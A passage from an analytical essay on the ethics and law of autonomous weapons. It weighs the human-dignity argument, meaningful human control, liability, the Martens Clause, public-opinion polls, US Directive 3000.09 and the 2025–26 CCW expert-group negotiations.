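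Most of the problems in the last column are technical, at least in principle. The argument from dignity starts by supposing that engineers have solved them.

### Being killed as a match

Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, an argument that also helped the campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) points out that this implies the weapons become acceptable once they can make the distinction. An argument based on human dignity would still apply if the technology improved, which makes it useful to a campaign but does not show that it is correct.

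Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, raised the question in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let lethal robots decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters as well as civilians, even if the robots could comply with the law of war and would save lives on average. If it is wrong, he wrote, no other consideration can justify using them.

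Heyns thought that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and, in doing so, reckon with each life lost. He noted that people let machines act as line umpires in sport but not as judges in court, and that legal systems are reluctant even to try people in their absence. At the UN talks in April 2016, in a statement quoted by the ICRC, he said that letting machines determine when and where to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects". They would become "zeros and ones" in the sights of a weapon that could not consider whether there was an alternative.

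The argument is strongest in its comparison with courts. Suppose a judge convicts a defendant by drawing lots, and the defendant happens to be guilty. He gets the sentence he deserves, but the court has still wronged him, because nobody considered his case. Now suppose identical warheads kill two enemy soldiers, both lawful targets. An operator watched the first for two minutes and decided to fire, while the second walked into the search area and matched a profile. On this argument, only the second soldier suffered the same wrong as the defendant, because nobody ever recognised him as a person and asked whether he should die. A more accurate munition would still be responding to sensor readings, even if it checked enough of them to ignore a heated dummy in uniform.

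The comparison is imperfect, since nobody owes an enemy soldier a trial. Sparrow tries to say what a soldier is owed instead, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In an essay on war and massacre, Nagel argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject" and express an attitude to him rather than just to the situation. On this view, an attacker acknowledges a man's humanity by asking whether he might be a civilian with a right not to be attacked. If the weapon launches the attack, this relationship between attacker and target seems to be missing.

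This also explains why Heyns does not think saving lives settles the matter. A society can hold that some ways of treating people are wrong regardless of what they achieve. As Lin notes in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015), the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable in its first article and covers the right to life only in its second.

### Whether a shell is any better

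A shell does not recognise anyone as a person either. Lin observes that we do not demand moral reflection of other weapons, and he suggests that the people who design and deploy autonomous ones might do the reflecting. Sparrow makes a similar objection to his own argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know who is there, and a mine kills someone whose identity is not settled when the soldier lays it. If Nagel's relationship can exist between those attackers and their victims, it can presumably exist between a commander and the people a munition kills, because the munition is the commander's tool. (Sparrow adds that the comparison might make people less comfortable with mines and missiles, instead of more comfortable with robots.)

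He therefore relies instead on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill someone expresses similar disrespect. He takes the public's revulsion as evidence of this, since shared conventions partly determine what counts as respect. This argument does not depend on the robot being an agent, and it explains how using a weapon could be wrong even when the death it causes is no more painful than any other.

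Sparrow's argument also depends heavily on public opinion. According to the ICRC, a 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found 56% against autonomous weapons and 24% in favour, but opposition was 69% in Russia and 31% in India. If convention decides what is disrespectful, it is unclear whose convention applies when an Indian unit fights a Russian one, or what happens if people get used to the weapons. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

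Jenkins and Purves think the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. In their reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect*, they add that if it would be permissible to send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would probably kill fewer civilians, then using the weapons is consistent with respect. This argument is strong where civilians are concerned, because a villager has a better claim to be kept alive than to have a human make the decision that kills her. For weapons that still kill civilians negligently, Sparrow answers that an attacker cannot justify killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. He also doubts that civilians' preference for robots over badly trained troops would justify using the robots, since the attacker is the one who limits them to those two choices. But neither answer applies to civilians who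 die despite every reasonable care, so a defender of dignity has to accept that insisting on a human decision could lead to some additional deaths.

Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, wants a ban on autonomous weapons but does not think dignity is the best argument for one. She agrees that these weapons violate human dignity in several ways, but so do other weapons that cause extreme suffering and, on some views, war in general. She thinks the dignity argument works best alongside others, and she is most convinced by the machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality. Rosert and Sauer warn that this kind of argument may lapse, but Sharkey sees no good reason to expect that programmers could give a machine the necessary moral understanding.

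The most detailed criticism she reports comes from the philosopher Birnbacher, in a 2016 chapter. He objects to writers who use "dignity" as a name for morality as a whole or to express disgust. He holds that dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a short list of basic rights, including rights not to suffer severe humiliation, not to live below a minimum quality of life, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. He thinks autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who may live in dread of an unpredictable machine overhead, though remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. He thinks soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out.

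Birnbacher's demand for precision is reasonable, but his point about soldiers is weak. Many conscripts cannot opt out, and a volunteer who accepts the risk of death has not accepted every way of being killed. That is why the law protects soldiers from poison gas and from orders to take no prisoners.

### What dignity adds to agency and responsibility

Defenders can answer the comparison with shells by saying that the gunners chose whom to attack, at least as a group, whereas nobody chose the man who matched the profile. But this answer relies entirely on human agency. If an attack violates dignity only when nobody has decided on it, the dignity requirement may be the same as the requirement for human agency.

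A report for the Böll Foundation, which Sharkey discusses, distinguishes the attacker's duty to base a killing on human judgement from the victim's right not to face a decision that leaves no possibility of appealing to an enemy's humanity. Human judgement and respect for dignity do not always go together. A soldier who humiliates a prisoner and then shoots him has decided on the killing and is responsible for it, but he has violated the prisoner's dignity. An officer may switch on a missile defence without deciding on any particular interception, but this violates no one's dignity because the targets are missiles.

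Dignity therefore helps to explain why the type of target matters. Agency and responsibility apply to the destruction of an empty bridge too. Killing is arguably graver than destroying property and so demands more of both, which explains why attacking people requires more care than attacking a missile. But it does not distinguish an attack on the soldier on foot from an attack on the carrier that kills the three men inside.

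The dignity argument is least convincing when the commander's intention is specific, as with the barrage on the enemy company in the wood. Suppose the commander instead releases the variant that targets people over that wood for five minutes. The barrage would have killed the same soldiers, perhaps more painfully. Heyns would object that the munition treats each soldier as data, but a barrage involves no assessment of individuals at all. It is therefore hard to defend treating the dignity violation as decisive here without also condemning the barrage. A better objection is that the munition would keep attacking individuals after the company had begun to surrender, whereas an officer correcting artillery fire could order the barrage to stop.

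The argument does not rule out killing at a distance. If the person who controls a sentry gun looks at the man on the screen and considers whether to shoot him, the main objection no longer applies. In a 2015 survey of 1,000 people cited by the ICRC, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than by an autonomous one.

### Objects with people inside

Armies could get round a rule that permitted attacks on objects but forbade attacks on people. A munition could search for handheld radios, which are objects, although nobody would use a munition on a radio unless someone was carrying it. A target profile of motorcycles is also close to a profile of riders. One test is whether the attacker would still want the strike if the people were somewhere else. A commander usually wants an enemy tank destroyed even if its crew is asleep in a farmhouse, but has no such interest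 in an abandoned motorcycle. The test is imperfect because trained crews can be harder to replace than tanks, and a commander may want to destroy the tank and kill the crew.

This test gives some support to treating tanks differently from soldiers on foot, because a strike on a tank is meant to destroy a machine and could succeed without killing anyone. But a gunner who burns to death in a troop carrier has still died without anyone considering him, even though the target profile described only the vehicle. This is why the ICRC is also concerned about weapons that are not aimed at people.

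Someone who accepts the dignity argument can extend it to every crewed target, leaving autonomous weapons only targets such as missiles, uncrewed aircraft and empty radar sites. That is consistent, but it would forbid using the 20-minute munition even against a column the commander had just seen, which the test of agency allows. Alternatively, they can treat the objection as a matter of degree and let other reasons outweigh it when the target is a tank. This second response fits the ICRC's position better. An enemy tank advancing on a town is dangerous whoever is driving it, and a crew that stays inside is probably still fighting. A soldier on foot may be attacking, running away, looking for a medic or trying to surrender, and the profile may match him equally well in each case.

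## When an attack is lawful but fails the ethical test, and the reverse

Judging an attack takes two tests. The legal test is whether it complied with the law of war. The ethical test, on the ICRC's standard, is whether a person decided on that specific attack and can answer for it. If the tests are independent, an attack can pass either one and fail the other. For example, a tank crew may have been a lawful target even though nobody considered them before they died, while a building that an officer studied for an hour before ordering its destruction may have been a hospital.

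### Four attacks

| Attack | Lawful? | Did someone decide on it who can answer for it? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer watches an enemy tank on video, checks that no civilians are near and orders a crew to destroy it | Yes | Yes | Little, unless they think the war itself is unjust |
| A commander releases the 48-hour munition, with no operator, over desert that holds no civilians. It destroys four tanks whose crews are still fighting | Yes, if the law regulates only effects | No. The commander had a reason to destroy armour in general, and nobody chose these tanks | Whether the release was already a breach |
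| An officer knows that a building is a working hospital and orders a missile strike on it | No | Yes | Whether an attack with no justification can meet the ICRC's standard |
| A commander releases the 48-hour munition, with no operator, over an inhabited town | No | No. The commander is to blame but decided on none of the victims | Whether the commander committed a crime |

The hospital strike passes the test of meaningful human control because the officer chose the building, knew what it was and had time to change his mind. The patients' deaths are entirely his doing. This verdict may look odd because people tend to hear "meaningful human control" as praise, but control only establishes whose act an attack was. One could object that the ICRC wants control to uphold moral responsibility, which it says requires a justification, and nothing justifies this strike. But if every unjustified attack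 counted as uncontrolled, nobody could use the standard to separate a deliberate crime from an attack triggered by a sensor match. It seems better to treat the ethical test as a test of who decided, and to condemn the officer for choosing to attack a hospital.

An attack can also pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose an officer knows that a ceasefire starts in an hour and orders a tank destroyed that threatens nobody. His order may be lawful, and he has certainly made a decision, but the crew's families would have good reason to condemn it.

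The desert release is the hardest case to classify. Only lawful targets died, but the law judges commanders by what they could expect at launch. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must ensure that every strike the munition might make would be lawful. Proportionality hardly arises in an empty desert because it concerns harm to civilians, but the commander would still have to be sure that no crew will surrender or lie wounded in its vehicle over two days and nights, and that destroying a tank will still bring a military advantage on the second night. A lawyer who accepts this reading would say that the release was a breach and that only luck kept the strikes lawful. A lawyer who thinks that the law regulates effects would reply that reasonable foresight is enough, and that crews in the middle of an advance seldom surrender.

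If the stricter lawyer is right, the desert release fails both tests, and the table needs a different example of a lawful attack that fails the ethical test. One is the earlier 20-minute release, which the commander approved because planning software had put it next on the list. It meets the strict reading's requirement for human judgement about whether an attack is lawful, since a staff lawyer judged it with care and an operator stood ready to abort it. It fails the ethical test because nobody had a reason for killing the crews. The two tests can therefore give different results on either reading, though less often on the strict one.

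Few people would defend releasing the munition over the town. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, including bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note in their 2021 SIPRI report. A commander who marks out a whole town as one search area comes close to that, although he could argue that the munition attacks vehicles one at a time. If it kills a family in a van, he is plainly to blame, even though he never decided to attack them.

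### Blame and legal liability

A person can break the law of war without committing a crime. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The officer who attacked the hospital easily meets this condition. The commander who released the munition over the town did not want to kill a family in a van, so a court would ask what he knew.

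The invented error rates from earlier show how much can depend on this. At one wrong match every 20 hours, a 48-hour search has a 91% chance of at least one, and a commander who had seen that figure could hardly deny knowing what would happen. At a tenth of that rate the chance is 21%, and he could truthfully say that he expected none. He might still have had no good reason to run the risk, in which case he is to blame, but a court that insisted on intent would probably acquit him. (The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a wider view in 2003, when it convicted a general over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo and held that recklessness could be enough.)

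Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, warn that a strike by an autonomous weapon might outwardly look like a war crime, while the operator, the commander and the manufacturer each plead that they played a small part or could not have predicted what a complex system would do. If nobody had the required state of mind, nobody is criminally liable. The ICRC adds that prosecutors may also lack the evidence to prove a state of mind that did exist. Neither difficulty excuses anyone morally, because people can be morally responsible for carelessness and for wrongs that nobody can prove.

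Command responsibility has a lower threshold, but it may not solve the problem because it concerns other people's crimes. A military commander can be liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the officer who released it is not liable as its superior. The officer's own superior might be liable for what the officer did, but only if it was a crime. If the officer lacked the necessary intent, there may have been no crime for the superior to prevent.

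State responsibility is easier to establish. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and it may have to pay compensation if it violates the rules. A claim requires proof of a breach, but usually not proof that any particular person had a guilty mind. The state may therefore owe compensation for the release over the town even if a court acquits the commander. If the release in the desert was lawful, the state owes nothing in law to the families of the tank crews, although they can still ask why their relatives died.

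A person can also be liable without being blameworthy. If an army made whoever activates a munition pay for damage caused by its errors, a careful commander would have to pay even when the supplier had hidden the defect that caused them. A government that takes office after a war inherits its predecessor's debts to victims, even if its ministers opposed the war. Rules like these can be sensible because they get victims compensated and give armies a reason to be careful.

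### The Martens Clause

People who want to turn the ethical objection into a legal one usually appeal to the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases that treaties don't cover, on the basis of custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens. Later treaties repeat it, including the four Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I.

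In the case of the desert release, the argument is that the clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with such munitions, and that the release is unlawful because humanity or the public conscience forbids killing people whom nobody chose to kill.

A government could object that the general rules on attacks already apply to every weapon, so the Martens clause has no gap to fill. It could also deny that the clause has the legal force to forbid anything. The SIPRI report finds states and experts divided over whether the clause is customary law, an independent source of law or only moral guidance. The public conscience could in principle outlaw a weapon directly if the clause is an independent source of law, but not if it is only moral guidance, however strongly people object.

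On a modest reading between these, the clause at least means that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. The commander could not defend the desert release merely by pointing out that there is no ban, but his critics would still have to say which rule he broke. This reading is the easiest to defend, but it gives critics of autonomous weapons much less than they want.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests the same caution. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the Martens Clause as relevant to new military technology, but could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty whose preamble calls any use of nuclear weapons "abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". No nuclear-armed state has joined it. In its position paper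 on autonomous weapons, the ICRC sets the clause aside and argues from the ordinary rules on attacks.

### What surveys can show about conscience

If the clause does bind, somebody has to establish what the public conscience dictates, and both supporters and opponents of a ban have looked to opinion polls. The newest are American. The polling firm Morning Consult conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours limits on military AI. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a poll for a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses an Ipsos survey in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds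 them* (Axios, 2025) covers a Gallup poll.

| Date and sample | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 March 2026, 2,200 US adults | Should lethal decisions "involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI? | 75% agreed, 11% disagreed | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Same poll | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life in war? | 29% agreed, 57% disagreed | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
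| 25 February 2026, 1,976 US adults | Should a human always make the final decision before any lethal force? | 79% said yes | Morning Consult |
| Same poll | Should the US research or deploy AI-controlled weapons? | 21% for deploying them, 49% for research only, 13% against any research | Morning Consult |
| January 2026, 1,000 people in each of nine countries | How appropriate, from 1 to 7, is a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention"? | Lowest of six military uses in every country, but below 4 only in the UK (3.89) | Jungherr and colleagues |
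| Published September 2025, Americans | Should the US develop AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts? | 48% opposed, 39% in favour | Axios |
| 2015, 1,000 people from 49 countries | Should states ban autonomous weapons? | 67% wanted all types banned; 85% opposed offensive use | ICRC |

Most people in these polls prefer a human to decide, which fits the older surveys described earlier, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. It is hard to disagree that killing should involve "meaningful human judgment", and the phrase leaves out what respondents would have to give up for it. The other March question called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which probably confused some people. The 75% and the 29% add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the sample wanted human judgement in lethal decisions and also agreed that AI weapons should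 sometimes decide alone.

The nine-country survey is the most careful of these and the least helpful to campaigners. In eight of the countries, average support for fully autonomous force was at or above the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The question described a defensive system, and support for an offensive one might well have been lower. Jungherr and colleagues also measured how strongly people believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. That belief predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system, but a person's general view of AI's benefits, for instance for the economy, predicted their answer about four times as strongly. If someone approves of an autonomous weapon because AI seems useful, their approval is weak evidence about their conscience.

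Many survey answers also depend on circumstances. Axios reports that Americans' views changed once they imagined another country working on autonomous weapons. In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of these attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether people object to the weapon itself or to its expected results. People who object to the expected results could change their minds after a few successful tests.

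A poll is therefore weak evidence of public conscience, even when the sample is good. Conscience suggests a considered moral judgement, and many respondents have had little occasion to form one. In February 2026, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military uses of its systems. A majority can also be wrong. If most people in a frightened country approved of torturing prisoners, it would not follow that the public conscience had come to permit it. It is also hard to see why opinion in nine countries should settle a rule for every country.

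The reasons people give are better evidence of public conscience than survey percentages. Good Authority, a political science website, considered the written comments in an earlier American survey more interesting for the Martens Clause than the percentages. The ICRC also counts the efforts of doctors, veterans, religious leaders and victims to get weapons banned as a demonstration of public conscience. These people had usually seen what the weapon did or thought hard about it. But a campaign attracts people who already agree with it, so the strength of this evidence also depends on how good their reasons are.

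### Would insisting on a human decision cost lives?

*Too brutal for war*, an American experiment on different types of weapon, found that expected civilian deaths had the strongest influence on whether people supported a strike. That sensible priority is the basis of the strongest objection to requiring human agency. If an unsupervised munition killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, a government that insisted on a human decision would be choosing to let more civilians die.

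The ICRC cites two sources for the claim that autonomous weapons might be more precise and reliable than weapons under direct human control, and so help armies respect the law and ethical values. One is a 2013 article on noncombatants by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. The other is a paper on the legal side of the argument, which the United States submitted to the UN talks in November 2017.

Soldiers' weaknesses make the claim plausible. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot the driver of a car that fails to stop, because he has a second to decide and will die if there is a bomb in it. A munition has no life to protect, so its makers can design it to wait for better information. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge for a dead friend. Accuracy is not always a reason to protect human judgement, either. By one estimate, most of the Australian cadets in the experiment described earlier would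 have shot a man carrying an oddly shaped camera.

The ICRC pointed out in 2018 that evidence was lacking that autonomous weapons do better at sparing civilians. It added that precision depends on how people use a weapon. A drone can hit exactly the house its crew aimed at and kill the wrong family because the intelligence was bad. Today's autonomous weapons mostly operate away from civilians, so a low civilian toll from them would prove little about their use on inhabited roads. A useful comparison would need crews and autonomous munitions that faced similar traffic, and an independent count of the dead. It would also have to record how many lawful targets each let go, because a weapon can spare civilians by hardly ever firing.

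Suppose, though, that good evidence becomes available. In a hypothetical campaign, an army encounters 1,000 enemy vehicles and 1,000 civilian vehicles that are easy to mistake for them. Crews deciding alone mistakenly fire on 40 civilian vehicles and let 100 enemy vehicles escape. The munition deciding alone mistakenly strikes 20 civilian vehicles and lets no enemy vehicles escape. In a third arrangement, the munition proposes each strike and an operator must approve it. The operator stops some of the mistaken strikes but also refuses 100 strikes on enemy vehicles. Each mistaken strike kills one civilian. The last two columns add the civilians whom the escaped vehicles later kill, under two assumptions about how dangerous those vehicles are.

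| Who decides | Wrong strikes | Enemy vehicles that escape | Civilian deaths if one dies for every ten escapes | Civilian deaths if one dies for every four escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews alone | 40 | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Munition alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Munition, with an operator who catches half its errors | 10 | 100 | 20 | 35 |
| Munition, with an operator who catches nine in ten | 2 | 100 | 12 | 27 |

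Insisting on crews without the munition would lead to 30 more deaths on the first assumption and 45 more on the second. If anything like these numbers were real, that would be very hard to justify. But the ethical standard does not require armies to do without the munition. An operator who can only approve or refuse the strikes it proposes cannot add a wrong one, so she can do harm only by blocking or delaying good strikes. On the first assumption, requiring her approval leaves the death toll unchanged if she catches half the errors and saves eight lives if she catches nine in ten. On the second, it leads to 15 more deaths if she catches half and seven more if she catches nine in ten. An operator who approves everything would leave the toll at 20 and would not be deciding anything, so nobody would have reason to require her approval.

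The comparison also assumes that the army attacks equally often whether it uses the munition or crews. A munition that is cheap and puts no crew at risk may tempt it to attack more often. With these figures, the munition's advantage over crews on the first assumption disappears once the army attacks two and a half times as often. This is plausible, since Kahn and colleagues link faster targeting software to American forces' ability to attack thousands of targets in a short time in Iran. The military results might justify the extra strikes, but their defenders could no longer claim that the weapon had spared civilians.

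When requiring an operator does lead to more deaths, defenders of human agency disagree about whether to keep the requirement. Purves and colleagues would let significantly fewer mistakes outweigh their objection, but Heyns would not, if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill. Heyns's position would be hard to defend to the families of the 15 extra dead, who could ask why their relatives had to die so that a person rather than a sensor would make the decision to kill enemy soldiers. A government might answer that the rule protects everyone in the long run, because without it other armies will use worse munitions with less care. That answer is reasonable, but it is a prediction about saving lives, and the families could ask for the evidence.

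So the requirement of human agency should probably give way when there is strong evidence that this would save many lives. Whether it would depends heavily on the time available. The ICRC doubts that protecting one's own soldiers is a good argument for autonomous targeting, since remote control protects them too, but it allows a possible exception where people cannot react fast enough, as in missile defence. A ship that waits for an operator's approval to intercept a missile could be sunk. An attack on a tank on an open road can usually wait a minute, and an army that wants to remove the operator in that case would have to show that the delay leads to more deaths than the operator's refusals prevent.

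## How states and suppliers have written the standard into rules

An officer who releases a munition works under written rules, including treaties, ministry directives and the terms on which companies sell software. A rule can protect human agency without mentioning ethics, and one that mentions ethics may not require anyone to decide on an attack. The invented 20-minute release, which a staff lawyer had cleared and the commander approved only because planning software had put it next on the list, is a good test of a rule. It would violate a rule that contains the ethical element but satisfy one that requires only legal compliance.

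### The 2019 principles and the ICRC's proposals

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 open with the statement that international law "as well as relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the expert group's further work. This statement applies to the diplomats in Geneva and puts no duty on a commander. The principle that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons comes closest to the ethical standard, but it does not describe what a person must do to carry that responsibility. A commander who approves the next target on a list is responsible in the sense that his name is on the order. Another principle covers the interaction between humans and machines, with the stated purpose of complying with international law. The commander's approval would satisfy the principles, which do not bind states in any case.

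In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the rest. It based the ban on weapons that target people on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the legal protection of civilians and of combatants who can no longer fight. The limits on other weapons cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision. The limits on duration, area and scale are meant to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". This is close to the ICRC's ethical definition of 2018, and it would exclude a long unsupervised search however few mistakes the weapon made.

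Even these proposals would not clearly cover the release from the list, which met every limit. They create the conditions in which a commander can decide, but leave it to the commander to do so. A treaty on weapons can hardly go further, and the rest has to come from training, orders and inspections that check for recorded reasons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is looser than "meaningful human control". The judgement applies to the use of force rather than the weapon, so a person may exercise it just once, at release. The design must allow for judgement, but that does not mean anyone will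 exercise it. The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

The phrase's flexibility is useful because a missile defence and a munition that hunts vehicles require different kinds of human involvement. But the phrase cannot settle a disputed case unless someone with authority decides what is appropriate there. The directive gives that task to senior officials, who must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts some supervised defensive weapons, provided that they select objects and not people as targets. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

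The directive contains something like the idea of agency. A weapon should complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise stop or request further instructions. However, those intentions can be general, so a weapon that attacked any armour in the square for 48 hours would meet this requirement if the commander had intended that.

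The 2023 version of the directive added a reference to the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, one of which requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for what they deploy. This principle relies on the same vague word, "appropriate", so reviewers who disagreed about whether approving the next item on a list was appropriate could both quote it in support.

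### How the ethical wording left the Geneva text

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years on a chair's draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) gave compliance with international law as the purpose of "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Ethics appeared among the suggested measures, under which states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, "as well as ensuring due regard for ethical considerations". The draft did not specify who should give ethics due regard or what would count as doing so. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, described the separation of legal and ethical obligations as one of the changes to the draft in January 2026.

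By the summer the wording had become stronger. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty welcomed a paragraph under which a responsible chain of command would ensure that a human can assess both legal obligations and ethical considerations. The release from the list might even have breached this rule, because the staff lawyer had made a legal assessment but nobody had made an ethical one.

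Israel objected to tying the assessment of legal and ethical considerations to a responsible chain of command. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel's delegate says that the link is confusing and mixes too many concepts, and proposes keeping only the first sentence of the point. Cameroon, by contrast, wanted the group to take ethical risks into account, and Panama spoke of a moral red line. According to a second United Nations transcript, the chair tried to reach a compromise on 3 September by splitting the disputed point into two items. He separated the opening from the rest because some delegations saw it as the essential part.

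The group dropped the compromise before adopting its report by consensus at the end of that session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the reference to ethical considerations among the cuts, along with references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not attribute the removal of the ethics reference to either. Days later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some fundamental changes at the last minute.

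The loss is smaller than it looks in one respect, since the measure was never going to bind anyone. But the adopted text has a narrower purpose. Human Rights Watch reports that it affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law, and that it limits the relevant law to the law of war. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described the scope differently to the states preparing the conference, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had argued that a similar phrase would include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. The difference could matter to a court, but it does not affect the release from the list, which broke neither the law of war nor human rights law.

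### Who has to judge, and when

The argument about legal wording took up far more of the session than the argument about ethics, and part of the legal argument was about human agency under a different term.

The chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase might suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the control that armed forces exercise over their capabilities. Pakistan replied that people take every control measure, such as drawing the search area, setting the time limit and choosing the target profile. Its delegate said that if the text describes only the judgement as human, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself.

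A second dispute concerned a proviso in the chair's wording, which let people exercise control indirectly if they determine, from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with the law. Israel thought this demanded too much because it might require a human determination for each use, and it wanted the paragraph to concern only the legal outcome. Pakistan thought it demanded too little because a state could satisfy the paragraph by making an honest determination in advance, whatever ability it then had to restrain the weapon. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. For example, the commander of the 48-hour munition may have taken great care at release and still have no capacity to restrain it on the second night.

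Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway read the Irish wording more narrowly, as requiring that a person be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

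Norway's reading seems to answer Singapore's objection as a matter of law. As a matter of ethics, an exception for incoming missiles would cover Singapore's case while keeping the requirement of meaningful human control for munitions that kill crews.

The ICRC took a middle position, telling the group that existing law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Denmark said that the law of war contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, although some human involvement is always necessary to comply with it. The United States and the United Kingdom had denied in 2025 that human control is itself a rule of that law, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records.

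Norway came closest to making the ethical argument, though it did not call it that. It wanted control to keep the weapon's operation in line with the intentions and judgements of the chain of command, so it asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements before people have to authorise more. If the 48-hour munition could strike only once before needing new approval, the commander would have to ask after each strike whether there was still a reason to destroy enemy armour. Each approval would still cover whichever vehicle came next, but it would be at most hours old, provided the munition stopped searching when the approval expired. The ICRC and Nigeria supported the limit on engagements, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. China found the references to duration and area too restrictive as well and would have kept only the types of target.

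When the group was about to adopt its report, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. No state has to accept this reading, but it shows how a government can join the consensus without changing its practice.

### A distinction hidden in the definition

The adopted report's definition of the weapons contains one idea that belongs to the ethical debate. The phrase "specific group of targets" helps to mark which weapons fall outside the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the group had understood this to mean a group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The definition still covers a weapon if people give it only a category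 and it then works out which objects in that category to strike.

This distinction is close to the one between shelling a company known to be in a wood and shelling a crossroads in case someone comes. The group drew it to settle which weapons to discuss, not to decide which attacks are ethical. But it shows that states can agree on wording that separates a target someone has chosen from anything that matches a description.

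The distinction would probably not take the 20-minute munition outside the definition, even when reconnaissance has just seen a column enter the square. The chair also stressed that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose, and the munition can strike any armoured vehicle that matches. A munition that could follow only the vehicles the commander had marked might fall outside the definition. Defining weapons by capability is sensible, since otherwise an army could exclude a weapon by describing its mission narrowly. What the commander knew about the column matters more than capability when judging a particular attack.

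### The missing ban on targeting people

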